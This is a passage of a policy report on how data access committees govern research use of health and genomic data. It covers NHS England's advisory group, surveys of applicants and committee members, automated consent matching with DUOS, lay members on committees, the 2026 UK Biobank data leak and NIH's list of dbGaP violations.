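The group's terms require it to write an annual report, which might show how often NHS England follows the group's advice. But NHS England had not given final approval to the 2023/24 report by May 2025, more than a year after the period ended.

Before a meeting, staff also discuss the application with the researchers, decide when it is ready and choose the papers members receive, described repeatedly in the minutes as a "curated set of documentation". Members sometimes ask questions in advance. For the Moorfields study, one member had already learned from the chief investigator that the team did not plan to add more patients. In July 2025 another application returned with answers to the group's comments before the group had approved the minutes that recorded those comments, and members were concerned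 that someone might have shown the applicant the draft. The early reply probably saved the applicant time, but it means that the official record can lag behind the negotiation.

The group's remit covers functions that NHS England took over from NHS Digital, and does not extend to all of NHS England's data. An independent member was surprised to learn this at the meeting on 13 March 2025, and saw a risk to public transparency. According to its minutes, NHS England had not mapped what data it released from where, but it could name the largest sources outside the usual process, including the Federated Data Platform, which brings together data from across the health service.

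The minutes may also cover fewer routine requests in future. In April 2026 the group broadly supported a precedent that would let staff approve requests to use OpenSAFELY, a service run by the University of Oxford that lets researchers analyse GP records without receiving them. A month earlier, the group had declined to support an OpenSAFELY project from Manchester, partly because its scope seemed open-ended. The precedent might exclude a project like that. NHS England planned to test the precedent on six applications, in two batches, with the group reviewing the results. But if staff wrongly decided that a project met the criteria, the minutes would contain no discussion that could reveal the mistake, unless the group later picked that application for a check.

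These records leave out researchers who read the requirements, estimated the delay and chose a different dataset or question. A committee with a 95% approval rate might be generous, or its form might be so daunting that only applicants sure of success complete it. Finding out which is true requires asking the researchers.

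## Surveys, interviews and tests of automated review

### How long applicants wait

In late 2010, a committee of the International Genetic Epidemiology Society surveyed the society's members about their experiences with dbGaP, and 175 of 643 (27%) responded in full (Simpson, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2014, *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing*). Eighty respondents had obtained data from dbGaP. Of these, 25 agreed that requesting data was easy and 39 disagreed. Thirty had completed the application and received the data in under three months, and another 30 in three to four months.

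The NIH committees accounted for only a small part of that time if their reviews were about as quick as the GAIN committee's, which typically took a week or two. The survey responses suggest that ethics review and institutional sign-off took up some of the rest. Thirteen of the 80 users needed approval from a full ethics board, 30 went through a quicker ethics review, and 12 worked at institutions that required neither. Fourteen disagreed that it was easy to find an official who could sign the form, a problem more common in Europe and at research institutes. Two researchers who wanted the same dataset could therefore face very different amounts of work before a committee saw either request.

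People with a grievance may have been more likely to answer the survey, which would make dbGaP look worse than it was. But Simpson and colleagues asked only people who had used the database about applying, so the answers leave out anyone who gave up. The survey is 16 years old, and NIH has changed its forms since then.

Lawson and colleagues cite interviews with geneticists who chose private companies' data over public datasets because it was easier to get. A genetic testing company's customers are not a cross-section of the population, so a slow public process can make research less representative. Mandatory sharing also put off some people who would have supplied data. In the 2010 survey, 26 respondents had decided against applying for NIH funding because of its data sharing policy. The most common reason was that their consent forms or ethics boards would not allow such broad sharing.

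More recent evidence from Britain describes longer waits. Cathie Sudlow led an independent review of the country's health data for the Chief Medical Officer for England, the National Statistician and a director of NHS England. HDR UK's *Independent review maps a route to transform the UK's health data system* (2024) reports that scientists often wait months or even years for secure access to data. The review itself (a copy published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2025) says that delays and obstacles have held up or prevented hundreds of studies, and that "far too many lives are unnecessarily lost or ruined" as a result. It also warns that Britain has lost some of the progress it made during the pandemic. These criticisms cover linking and analysing data as well as getting permission to use them, so access committees are responsible for only part of the problem.

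*The Road to Hell Winds on* (Taylor, Pagel and colleagues, 2026) describes the experience of a University College London team that linked five national datasets. Delays in getting data for such studies can last years, and the team still had difficulties after the data arrived because keeping access took so much administrative work. The account covers a single project and comes from the people who did that work.

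The regulators' figures look much better. The Health Research Authority's *Our response to the creation of the new Health Data Research Service* reports that in 2024, 99% of the applications that the Confidentiality Advisory Group reviewed received a final outcome within its 60-day target. Both accounts can be true because a team that needs several datasets may have to satisfy several bodies, each of which measures only its own part of the wait. Every body can therefore meet its target while the team waits a year. Kaye and colleagues found that researchers using Finland's FINRISK study also had to apply separately for links to other registries.

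### What committee members report

Lawson and colleagues' survey of committee members ran from March to June 2022. About two-thirds of the 35 respondents worked in North America or Europe, and the rest worked in four other regions. The table gives counts, not percentages, because the sample is small and some respondents skipped questions.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How many members serve on the committee? | 2–4: 11; 5–10: 14; over 10: 6 |
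| Who reviews a request? | Everyone: 13; some members: 18; one member: 4 |
| How does the committee decide? | Majority vote: 13; unanimity: 13; the chair decides: 5; individual members decide: 1 |
| How long does a review take? | Under a week: 12; one week: 2; 2–3 weeks: 10; 4–5 weeks: 7; over 6 weeks: 2 |

The survey is good evidence that committees work in all these ways, but weak evidence of how common each one is. For example, ten of the 35 respondents (29%) named disagreement among members about the permitted uses as a common cause of delay. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 45%. This sample was not random, and because Lawson and colleagues surveyed individuals anonymously, several respondents could have come from the same committee.

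The order of the causes is more reliable, because some of the gaps are large. Twenty-five respondents blamed incomplete applications, and ten blamed disagreement over permitted uses. Twelve mentioned difficulty verifying a researcher's identity, and eight mentioned checking the institution. Applicants might reply that the forms are too demanding. In a follow-up study, *A qualitative interview study to determine barriers and facilitators*, Rahimzadeh, Baek and colleagues (2024) collected application forms from committees, which ranged from 3 to 18 pages.

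Waits are also longer when a project needs data from several committees, because the researcher has to wait for the slowest. Lawson and colleagues estimate that a researcher who applies to four committees is likely to wait at least a month. Nine of the 33 people who answered the question said their committee took four weeks or more. If that share holds generally and the committees work independently, the chance that at least one of four takes that long is 1 − (24/33)⁴, or 72%.

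The survey doesn't establish that committee service is unpaid, though people sometimes describe it that way. Many members whose job descriptions left out the work presumably did it during paid hours, even though their employers had not formally set that time aside. Half of those who answered said requests were increasing, and almost nobody reported a decline. Six respondents said their committee received more than 100 new requests a month, but only two said theirs reviewed that many. Some committees may have been falling behind, or busy respondents may have given rough estimates.

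Twenty of the 32 respondents often or always looked at the original consent form when they assessed a request, while the other 12 rarely or never did. Those 12 work more like the dbGaP committees, which take the limitations as given. Reading the form may help a committee catch an earlier mistake, but it also gives members more wording to disagree about.

### What members think their job is

Shabani and Borry interviewed 20 committee members and experts about the purpose of access review. According to *Genomic data sharing* (Shabani, 2016), the interviewees thought privacy breaches were possible but not imminent. They could recall only a few cases in which anyone had re-identified genomic data. Many valued controlled access mainly because it maintained public trust. One member argued that people would trust science only if they felt somebody was managing the data.

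The interviewees were less sure how to handle research that might be politically or culturally sensitive, such as studies of ancestry. They saw the problem but felt that their committees were not ethics committees. Such a project may end up with nobody responsible for its ethics, because an ethics board may have approved only the original data collection, while the access committee assumes that ethics is someone else's job.

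The interviewees also doubted that they could check what researchers did with data after approval. Shabani, Thorogood and Borry (2016), in *Who should have access to genomic data*, add that members found the penalties for misuse unclear and worried especially about data that crossed borders. They wanted the researchers' institutions to take an active part in supervision, but they did not want heavier oversight, because very few of them had reported a violation and they did not expect major ones. This reasoning is partly circular, since a committee that rarely checks on researchers will discover few violations.

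Verlinden, Nys and colleagues (2016), in *Qualitative study on custodianship of human biological material and data*, interviewed 28 people, mostly in Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and Scandinavia. The interviewees included people who ran biobanks, researchers, drug company staff and patient representatives. All thought a biobank should apply the same criteria to universities and companies, and to its own researchers and outsiders. They disagreed about whether the biobank should judge a project's scientific quality, though most thought it could.

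Several interviewees wanted strong guarantees that the committee would be independent of the researcher making the request, such as the involvement of an outside expert. Suggested members included patient representatives, doctors, lawyers and ethicists. Two of the lawyers interviewed proposed that legislation should set the access criteria, leaving biobanks little discretion, and that an appeal body should check whether committees applied the criteria fairly. Verlinden and colleagues also recommend that committees explain their decisions, which would give an appeal body more information to review.

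Interviews like these can uncover problems that the writer of a questionnaire might not think of, but they can't measure how often a committee favours a colleague or lets a harmful project through.

### How software reads a data use limitation

A computer can compare a research plan with the limits on a dataset's use if both are written in a fixed vocabulary. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, a nonprofit that develops standards for sharing data, approved one called the Data Use Ontology in 2019. An ontology is a vocabulary arranged so that a computer can identify when one term is a type of another. *The Data Use Ontology to streamline responsible access to human biomedical datasets* (Lawson, Cabili and colleagues, 2021) describes a version with 25 terms. "Permissions" state the broad kind of research allowed, such as any research, any health research or research on a particular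 disease. "Modifiers" add conditions, such as a ban on commercial use.

Suppose a dataset's consent form allows only diabetes research. Someone reads the form and tags the dataset as "disease specific research", with a code for diabetes from a standard list of diseases. A researcher who wants to study kidney damage caused by diabetes then tags the request with the code for that condition. The software matches the request to the dataset because the list classes the condition as a type of diabetes. A request to study depression doesn't match. A request for general health research doesn't match either, because a request must fall entirely within the permitted use.

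The same method quickly answers the harder question of whether obesity research counts as diabetes research. If the list doesn't class obesity as a type of diabetes, the software finds no match. It will give the same answer every time, whereas two committees might disagree. But the software compares only the codes, so it can't take into account how closely a particular study connects the two conditions, as a committee could.

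Some of the difficulty comes from the consent forms. According to the 2021 paper, committees have interpreted a ban on "commercial use" in two ways. Some refused to give companies the data at all, while others let companies use the data for non-commercial research and stopped universities from using it for commercial purposes. A standard tag makes everyone apply the same interpretation from then on, but it can't show which one the participants had in mind when they signed.

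By early 2021, data holders had tagged more than 200,000 datasets with the vocabulary, but 203,900 of these belonged to a Japanese network that counted each sample as a separate dataset. The other holders had tagged about 2,500 in total.

In *Aligning NIH's existing data use restrictions to the GA4GH DUO standard*, Lawson, Ghanaim and colleagues (2023) compared the vocabulary with about 3,600 sets of limitations in dbGaP. They could express 91% of the limitations in its terms, and about 5% were unclear. After five experts, mostly chairs of NIH committees, considered the unclear cases, the share they could express rose to 93%. About half of the rest fitted partially. The 112 that didn't fit at all included limitations to a field of research, such as aging or smoking, and to a loose group of disorders, such as problems with eye movement.

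Experts had to decide some of these cases, which shows that the matching is only as accurate as the tags. If someone tags an old study too permissively, the software will consistently approve uses that the participants never agreed to. Lawson and colleagues recognise the risk of reinterpreting a consent form after people have signed it. They recommend that new studies put the standard terms in the form itself, so that nobody has to translate it later.

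### The test against human committees

The Broad Institute, a large genetics research center in Massachusetts, built the Data Use Oversight System (DUOS) to do this matching, and its staff tested it. In *Empirical validation of an automated approach to data use oversight*, Cabili, Lawson and colleagues (2021) tried to translate the limitations on selected datasets from the institute's own repository into the standard terms. They succeeded for 118 of 123 limitations (96%) and for all 52 research proposals. The software's decisions agreed with the human committee's in every case.

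Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022) report a comparison of 51 requests in *Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management*. If a test finds no disagreements in 51 cases, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 6%. Australian BioCommons reports over 90% agreement in testing in a guide to managing data access, so the software may not match committees perfectly on other requests.

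A high rate of agreement can also be easier to achieve than it looks. A program that approved every request would have agreed with the GAIN committee about four times in five. Identifying the requests that a committee should refuse is harder, and a test needs many such requests to show whether the software can identify them.

The test treated the committee's decision as the correct answer. That is reasonable for finding out whether software can replace a committee's work, but it can't show that either was right. If a limitation misstates what participants agreed to, the committee and the software will make the same mistake, and the test will count it as agreement.

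The comparison covered only whether the stated research fits the dataset's limitations. It did not test whether software can detect that an applicant is lying about the purpose, that a university's computers are insecure, or that a permitted study might stigmatise an ethnic group. In the 2022 paper, Rahimzadeh and colleagues suggest leaving several kinds of request to people, including requests for unusual uses that don't translate well into standard terms, requests from applicants without institutional backing, and requests for projects that could harm a community.

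The committee members in the 2022 survey blamed delays on incomplete forms far more often than on disagreements about permitted uses. A program that rejected forms with a missing signature or ethics letter might therefore save more time than one that interpreted consent, and it would be much less controversial. The members Rahimzadeh and colleagues interviewed were most enthusiastic about using software for such checks. One, who served on a committee of nine directors and professors, complained about how long it took all nine to read an application.

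The interviews took place in 2022 with 17 committee members in seven countries. All of them rejected fully automating access decisions. They doubted that software could understand the ethical and cultural context of a dataset, and some wanted to know first how the public would react. One said that some information in a request does not "neatly fit into check boxes".

The survey answers were less negative. When Lawson and colleagues asked about software that would approve or reject some types of request without human review, only 8 of 35 respondents had no interest. Sixteen were interested but unsure how it would work, and ten were interested in using it for data that participants had released for general research. The two results are compatible, since someone can accept automatic decisions for simple requests and still want people to decide the rest. But the two groups weren't independent,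 because Rahimzadeh and colleagues recruited interviewees from the survey respondents and from the working group that some of the researchers led. They acknowledge that people who knew their work may have told them what they wanted to hear.

Lawson and colleagues planned in 2023 to start with data for general research use and move gradually to more restricted data. This order is sensible if the main risk is misreading consent, because general-use data has hardly any restrictions to misread. However, the matching is also least useful for that data, since nearly every request will pass. A person reading the request might still notice that the project could harm a group, and automatic approval would remove that chance unless someone else read the research statement.

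The main argument for automation is the volume of requests. Cabili and colleagues found that requests to dbGaP had grown exponentially since 2006, and concluded that manual review could not keep up. Software can help without making the final decision. In 2022 the Broad Institute was using DUOS to suggest a decision, which the committee could then accept or reject. However, a busy reviewer who has seen the software get many requests right may not check the next one carefully.

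### Do lay members change decisions?

One interviewee in the 2024 study said that one reason to keep people on committees is that community members might raise concerns a scientist would miss. Many members of the public also want outsiders to have a say. *What can data trusts for health research learn from participatory governance* (Milne, Sorbie and Dixon-Woods, 2021) describes an exercise in British Columbia in which 25 people spent two weekends designing rules for a biobank. They heard from experts, questioned them and debated the issues in groups. They strongly agreed that the biobank should have a governing body independent of its funders and researchers, but differed more on who should sit on it.

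Participants in other exercises of this kind have also called for long-term community oversight. These exercises show what people think after they have had time to learn about a subject, which is more useful than a quick opinion poll on a question few have considered. But a group of 25 can't represent a whole province, and wanting an independent body is not quite the same as wanting lay members on it. NHS Digital's 2015 consultation is more direct evidence on lay membership, because respondents specifically asked for lay people. However, people who answer an official consultation about health data are probably unusually interested in the subject.

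Organisers can also limit what the public can decide. Before UK Biobank opened, it consulted people about consent and oversight, and critics complained that the public could not question the project's basic assumptions or set the agenda. NHS England's *Health and social care data public panel* describes a current group with lay members that helps shape communications and plans for public engagement, including a large-scale exercise on data. The panel's views inform decisions about NHS data programmes, but it does not review individual requests.

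Some committees give participants a direct part in access decisions. METADAC, a British committee that decided on access to data and samples from eight long-running studies, could make decisions only when at least one of its two "study-facing" members attended. These members had taken part in research studies, but not in the eight that METADAC oversaw, so they could speak from experience without having a personal stake in the data. The ethics and law committee of the Avon Longitudinal Study of Parents and Children similarly needs at least two of the study's own participants for a quorum. A separate committee of 30 participants meets every two months to comment on the study's plans.

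Genomics England, a government-owned company that runs a national library of genomes, has a panel of participants, some of whom sit on its Access Review Committee. Its 2026 advertisement for a new committee chair, *Chair of Access Review Committee (ARC)*, offers £7,883 a year for about 16 to 19 days' work. The chair's listed duties include supporting participant members to take an active part in discussions and decisions. The committee may meet only four times a year, and members comment on applications through an online portal between meetings. Participant members who have the time and confidence to use the portal could therefore influence many more decisions than those who only attend meetings.

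These rules ensure that participants are present, but not that they influence decisions. Milne and colleagues warn that putting participants on access committees could become a "tokenistic quick fix" unless the committees have clear criteria for choosing them and a clear role for them. Experts still dominate most access committees that have public members, and METADAC's chair and most of its members were also experts.

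The best evidence of influence in their review comes from the Mayo Clinic's biobank in the United States, which has a community board of 20 people. The board's recommendations are not binding but often become part of the biobank's policies and decisions. For example, the board helped decide what the biobank should do when research unexpectedly reveals something about a participant's health. The board's two co-chairs, one of them a community member elected by the board, also vote on the biobank's access committee. The board's record suggests that a lay group can change general policy. The evidence that it can change decisions on individual requests is weaker, because Milne and colleagues don't compare the access committee's decisions with those it would have made without the community co-chair.

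Michigan has a similar board for its collection of newborn babies' blood spots. The board represents patients' organisations and civil society groups, and meets twice a year to advise on research uses and policy. Milne and colleagues found little published information about the board's results. Their review was not systematic, so they may have missed studies. But they are sympathetic to public involvement and had reason to report a clear success if they found one.

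The published minutes of NHS England's group don't settle whether lay members make a difference either, because they rarely identify what a lay member said. Researchers could settle it with an experiment that gave the same past requests to two committees that differed only in whether they had lay members, much as Cabili and colleagues gave the same requests to people and software. They could compare the conditions each committee imposed as well as the approvals, because a lay member might leave the decision unchanged but persuade the others to require clearer information for patients.

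## Cases in which approved access went wrong

In interviews with researchers, many committee members doubted they could check what happened to data after approval. UK Biobank's investigation of the 2026 sale listings and NIH's list of incidents at dbGaP give the most detailed accounts of what they might have missed.

### Three listings on a Chinese marketplace

On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to warn that someone was offering its participants' data on Xianyu, Alibaba's consumer-to-consumer marketplace. Staff went through more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers, according to UK Biobank's report that June. Most offered help with analysis or summary statistics that were already public. Three appeared to offer records on individual volunteers.

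UK Biobank replaces participants' names with codes and can tell which project received which codes, so it could trace a listing from a seller's screenshot alone. It traced one listing, which described records on all 500,000 volunteers, including diagnoses, to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The lead investigator there said a postgraduate outside the project had used a colleague's login to export the data. It traced another to Tongji Hospital, where the lead investigator blamed a temporary employee who had also got in through a registered researcher's account.

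UK Biobank had not fully explained the remaining listing when it published the report. The codes in the screenshot came from a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital. But when that hospital contacted the seller and examined the dataset on offer, the dataset turned out to be one UK Biobank had supplied to a different project, at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. Later that month another anonymous researcher reported a Chinese company that offers training in medical data analysis. A screenshot in the company's course materials came from a project at Soochow University, but UK Biobank could not conclusively link the informant's data sample to any project.

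UK Biobank banned the hospitals it held responsible, and Alibaba removed the listings. In *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons*, Murray (2026) said that the marketplace, Xianyu, did not believe anyone had bought the data. This is limited reassurance, because Xianyu only carries the advertisements. Sellers deliver data by other means, such as cloud storage, so Xianyu's records can't rule out a deal made elsewhere. A contractor working for UK Biobank obtained an extract of real participant data, which shows that at least one seller could deliver.

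UK Biobank closed its research platform at the government's request on 23 April, just before the minister spoke. It had agreed not to tell participants before then, and it sent emails and letters to about 425,000 of them between 28 April and 7 May. Many therefore learned of the breach from the news, which UK Biobank found was the main cause of their dissatisfaction. By 22 May, 276 people had asked to withdraw, of whom 158 had confirmed, 109 were undecided and nine had changed their minds. A similar number had withdrawn after earlier press reports that researchers in China were using the data with permission.

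UK Biobank already had controls meant to detect exposed data, and it paid a company to monitor the internet and the dark web, but neither found the listings. The independent risk expert who advised the investigation concluded that UK Biobank might never have known about them without the tip-off.

### How the records left the platform

From 2012, researchers approved by UK Biobank downloaded de-identified data to their own computers and promised to delete the data when their project ended. UK Biobank opened its online platform to all researchers in 2021, mainly because whole genome sequences were too large to send out. Other data remained available for download.

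In mid-2024, UK Biobank stopped most downloads and made researchers work on the platform. It marked every file it supplied as non-downloadable. But researchers needed to export their results, which journals require for publication, and the platform could not distinguish results from participants' records. UK Biobank believes the people behind the three listings altered tables of records and then exported them. The rules forbade this, and every user had to take a training course, but the platform did not enforce the ban.

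The company that runs the platform alerts UK Biobank to unusual downloads, but only after they have happened. Earlier alerts had led UK Biobank to require more than a password to log in. The extra requirement helps if a password is stolen but does little if a colleague lends out an account. The hospitals' explanations don't make clear whether the colleagues had cooperated.

Output checking is meant to close this gap. A checker would let a researcher take out a table of average blood pressure by age group, but would stop a file with one row for each volunteer, even if someone had renamed the columns. The checker would also question a table showing that two people in a small district had a rare disease, because a neighbour might recognise them. UK Biobank advised researchers to round or remove such small numbers, but left them to do it themselves.

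*Trust without safeguards*, a commentary from the BMJ's publisher, argues that researchers are not experts in this kind of risk. A well-run service therefore decides separately who may analyse the data and what may leave the service, and has someone independent review the files. The commentary calls UK Biobank an outlier among British data services.

Trained AI models will be harder to check than tables, because a file of model weights has no rows of personal data for a checker to find. But UK Biobank's investigators saw a reasonable prospect that someone could prompt a model trained on participants' records to reproduce those records.

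UK Biobank knew well before the breach that its platform lacked output checks. In 2025 it agreed with NHS England and the government to keep GP records off the platform until checks were in place, and it spent much of that year specifying an automated system for them. Meanwhile, researchers could still export files made from the data already on the platform. In March 2026, a month before the tip-off, medConfidential warned that the platform seemed to have no output checking and that nobody independent had assessed it against the Five Safes.

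UK Biobank waited because it estimated that checking exports by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, given how many researchers use the platform. It hoped software could do most of the work more consistently. The estimate may well be right for a service that keeps up with demand. But after the breach UK Biobank planned a manual system with limited capacity, which suggests that it could have chosen slower exports earlier, though this would have hindered some research.

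### Copies already outside

Even perfect output checking can't recover the data that researchers downloaded before 2024. The Oversight Committee's report gives these figures:

| Downloaded data | Number |
|---|---|
| Projects that received downloads, 2012 to mid-2024 | More than 4,000 |
| Institutions that could download data before August 2024 | About 1,500 |
| Institutions that had not confirmed deletion after their contracts ended | About 700 |
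| Institutions with exemptions from the 2024 download restrictions | About 200 |
| Unfinished projects still holding downloads in April 2026 | About 1,200 |

The 700 institutions may have deleted the data without reporting it. UK Biobank can't tell which did, although the contract lets it audit them. The unfinished projects are allowed to keep their copies until the projects end, the last by April 2027. Most of the exemptions run to the end of 2026. UK Biobank introduced them after medical imaging researchers complained that the platform lacked the tools they needed.

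Researchers can expose these copies through carelessness. Journals commonly ask scientists to publish their analysis code, and some scientists have uploaded participants' data with it to public sites such as GitHub. Other people can then copy the files before UK Biobank gets them removed. The PHG Foundation's *What the UK Biobank data exposure should mean* describes this as a well-known weakness of sharing de-identified data: once the data leave a controlled environment, the data holder has little effective oversight of copies.

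Moving the remaining projects to the platform would reduce this risk, because researchers can't accidentally publish files that aren't on their laptops. But this only works for copies whose holders cooperate.

### Who investigated

The board set up the Oversight Committee on 24 April and endorsed its report on 1 June. UK Biobank says the members were three trustees and two external members of its Information Governance Committee, plus an independent security expert. The expert, whom the report doesn't name, advised the five members and wrote a separate commentary.

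Ferguson, the chair of the Access Committee, was not the only investigator who was also under investigation. Bernard Taylor, who led the inquiry, also chaired the Information Governance Committee, which had set up UK Biobank's crisis procedures. The inquiry found that those procedures had worked well, except that staff were too slow to alert the board. Three of the inquiry's five members were assessing their own committee's work. Their conclusion may still be fair, since the independent expert also thought the initial response was fast and effective.

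Taylor and Ferguson interviewed seven executives and two participants in a single day, with the expert present. UK Biobank's head of participant engagement had chosen the two participants. The committee depended heavily on the Chinese hospitals' own accounts of what happened there and acknowledged that it had little opportunity to verify them. It also didn't know who the sellers were or what they wanted.

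The report openly acknowledges many of UK Biobank's failings. It includes an apology for slow policing of researchers and discloses that the full board heard about the listings a week after the tip-off. But it doesn't examine who decided in 2024 to move researchers onto a platform without output checks, or whether the trustees understood the risk. An outside investigator would probably have started with that decision, because UK Biobank had already identified lost or exposed data as its most serious strategic risk, as the independent expert noted.

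### Nine recommendations

The Oversight Committee made nine recommendations, and UK Biobank accepted them all.

| Subject | Action |
|---|---|
| Reporting to the board | A standing committee to hear of relevant incidents within 24 hours |
| Telling participants | The means to email or post a message to everyone on the same day |
| Security of UK Biobank's systems | An external review |
| Access procedures | An end-to-end review, including monitoring and penalties |
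| Detecting misuse | A dedicated security team |
| Data already downloaded | Confirmation of deletion, with audits based on risk |
| Exports from the platform | Manual checks, followed by automated ones |
| Re-identification | External research, commissioned with other data holders |
| Risk | A fresh decision by the board on how much risk it will accept |

The review of access procedures matters most for a data access committee. It is supposed to establish which safeguards depend on technical controls and which on reports, policies or legal obligations. In April 2026, for example, a researcher altered participants' records and exported them as results, and the only safeguards against this were policy and training.

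An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thought the recommendations were strong enough and called the end of participant-level downloads the most important change. That judgement holds for the old copies, but the April data came from the platform itself, so remote access keeps data on the platform only if exports are also controlled.

Other commentators wanted more than better technical controls. *UK Biobank breach prompts the field of genomics to rethink open science* quotes an argument that remote access can't fully prevent misuse by authorised users, such as photographing a screen. It calls for an international agreement that combines real-time auditing with legal accountability and penalties. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argues that oversight should be proportionate to the risk, continue for as long as researchers have the data, and supplement the review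 of applications.

On 2 July the government issued its own guidance, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026). According to the Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026), the guidance is based on the Five Safes, and the head of the Health Research Authority welcomed it.

### The long closure

UK Biobank first told researchers that the platform would be back in early May. Some of them soon faced missed thesis deadlines and threatened funding milestones, though they had done nothing wrong. In *UKB-RAP*, chief executive Collins (2026) then announced a phased return from September, with six extra months for every project. Researchers would at first be able to analyse data but not download results. Manual checks would follow later in 2026, and automated ones by early 2027. The Oversight Committee's report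 dates the full automated system slightly later, between April and June 2027.

UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* set three conditions for restoring access. Outside experts had to confirm that the platform was secure, the public bodies that supply health records had to be satisfied, and each institution had to be up to date with its training, annual reports and deletion of old data. The last condition gives UK Biobank leverage over those of the 700 institutions that still want access, but not over a university that has finished its research and doesn't plan to return.

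The platform was still closed when the September date passed. On 22 October, Collins reported that an independent security firm had confirmed that the platform met its requirements, according to *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), an article in the Chinese business publication Caixin. UK Biobank was then waiting for approval from the government and the health data bodies. The article added that UK Biobank planned tougher checks on researchers and institutions, more active monitoring and stronger penalties.

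By early December, a staged reopening was at least close. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to a session on 16 December about the new platform, the staged reopening and what they may take out. The notice doesn't show whether anyone had regained access.

UK Biobank had therefore set up the board's standing committee and obtained outside assurance about the platform. It was also using the reopening to enforce deletion. It does not appear to have published the results of the access review, which would show whether it intends to change who makes the decisions.

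### What a different committee could have changed

A more independent committee would probably have approved the same projects. The hospitals had passed UK Biobank's access test, and the applications did not name the two people whom the lead investigators blamed, so no committee could have assessed them.

Independence could have mattered when UK Biobank decided how researchers would use the data. NHS England refused to supply new GP records until output checks were in place, so those records weren't on the platform when the breach happened. It could insist on the checks because UK Biobank wanted the records. A committee that only judges applications has no comparable power, but if UK Biobank had needed a committee's approval to open the platform, that committee could have demanded output checks for all the data.

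Lay members would probably have made more difference after the breach than before it. UK Biobank met its Participant Advisory Group on 27 April, four days after the minister's statement, and the group helped shape the letters. If participants had taken part in the earlier decisions, they might have objected to learning about their data from the news. They might also have asked why exports were unchecked, though any trustee could have asked the same question.

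Fuller public records might have exposed the problem with old downloads sooner. A yearly count of institutions that had not confirmed deletion would have shown outsiders that UK Biobank was losing track of its data, and naming those institutions might have embarrassed some into replying. Penalties are also less likely to deter researchers who never hear about them. medConfidential's *Biobank’s (April) Breach in Context* criticises UK Biobank for claiming to have sanctioned a university over an earlier failure when its public list shows no obvious project closed for breaking the rules.

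None of these changes would have stopped someone from using a colleague's login to export a disguised table. Output checking could have, if the checker had recognised the disguise.

### Thirty-eight incidents at dbGaP

Most incidents at dbGaP were less dramatic. NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* briefly describes 38 cases between 2007 and July 2018. The table sorts them by main problem.

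| What went wrong | Cases |
|---|---|
| NIH's software or file handling failed | 9 |
| A researcher did work outside the approved request | 7 |
| The supplier of the data made a mistake | 7 |
| A researcher shared, stored or moved data improperly | 6 |
| A researcher published or presented results too early | 4 |
| An access committee made a mistake | 4 |
| A user's institution had weak security | 1 |

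The largest group of cases resulted from NIH's own technical failures. In one, a committee refused a request, but a software bug recorded the decision as an approval and the applicant downloaded the data. In another, NIH swapped the limitations on two datasets. In a third, it labelled data reserved for non-profit research as open to general research. In a fourth, it mixed up participants who had agreed only to research on one disease with those who had agreed to general research. Neither the committees' members nor their minutes affected these cases. NIH corrected the software and added checks.

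Mistakes by data suppliers could affect many people before anyone noticed. One investigator submitted data from 77 participants who had not consented to broad sharing, and 64 approved users downloaded the files. NIH asked all of these users to destroy their copies and their analyses, and they confirmed that they had. A committee that takes the supplier's stated limits on data use as given, as NIH's committees do, can't catch this kind of error.

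The committees were responsible for four incidents. In two, they approved requests by mistake, including one that conflicted with the dataset's limitations. In the third, a committee approved an application that named no director of information technology. In the fourth, a committee failed to check whether an applicant who had worked on the original study could identify its participants. A second reader or a simple program might have prevented most of these. The cases show no sign of favouritism, so more independent members would probably not have helped.

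### Research that nobody approved

Seven dbGaP users did research outside their approved requests. In the best documented case, a researcher used datasets for a purpose that the datasets' use limitations did not allow. The researcher put the results in a manuscript that went to a journal and to a preprint server, which hosts papers before peer review. NIH suspended the researcher for six months and confirmed that the data and all the analyses, including those in the paper, had been destroyed. It also recommended that a senior official at the institution review the researcher's future requests. NIH gives no names and doesn't describe the subject of the research.

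The committee had presumably approved an acceptable plan, and the researcher did something else. A more independent committee could not have foreseen that from the application. Public records might help catch such a case, because dbGaP posts approved research statements and anyone can compare them with the published paper. Only technical controls could prevent the work, and they would have to detect a forbidden question from the analysis itself. That is difficult because scans for genes linked to diabetes and to depression can use almost the same code.

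NIH's penalties were mild. Five of the seven researchers lost access for three months, and the other two, whose work also violated the datasets' use limitations, lost it for six. NIH also suspended three users for six months each because they published or presented results before the end of a dataset's embargo, which gives the scientists who produced the data a head start. Publishing early could therefore bring a longer suspension than using participants' data for research that no committee had seen.

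*Protecting health data at UK Biobank* reports that in 2024 a group promoting racist pseudoscience was filmed claiming to have obtained UK Biobank data. The claim doesn't establish that the group had the data or how it got them. If an approved researcher passed them on, the group would have obtained them without having to apply to the access committee.

### Why the rate is too low

The 38 incidents amount to about one for every 1,100 requests that NIH had approved by July 2018. Incidents of research outside the approved purpose amount to about one for every 6,000. Both rates are rough, because one project can involve several requests, which makes the rate per project higher, and because many of the 38 incidents were not caused by a researcher who had requested data.

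The larger problem is detection. Only ten of NIH's descriptions include how the problem was found. In eight, a researcher or an institution noticed the error, which was often their own. In the other two, NIH found the fault in its own databases. In none did NIH discover misuse by inspecting a researcher's computers. The list therefore mostly records honest mistakes by people willing to report them, and someone who meant to misuse the data would be much less likely to appear on it.

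If NIH detected one in ten cases of unapproved research, for example, the true number would be about 70, or one for every 600 approvals. If it detected one in a hundred, the rate would be about one in 60. The table does not show which assumption is closer. UK Biobank's monitoring missed a public advertisement for half a million people's records, which is a reason to suspect that detection can be poor.

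Incident reports are even less informative about the harm that committees prevent. If a committee rejects a dishonest applicant, or the paperwork deters one, there is no incident to report. To estimate this benefit, researchers would have to compare misuse of similar datasets released with and without committee review.

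## How outside researchers get access to frontier models today

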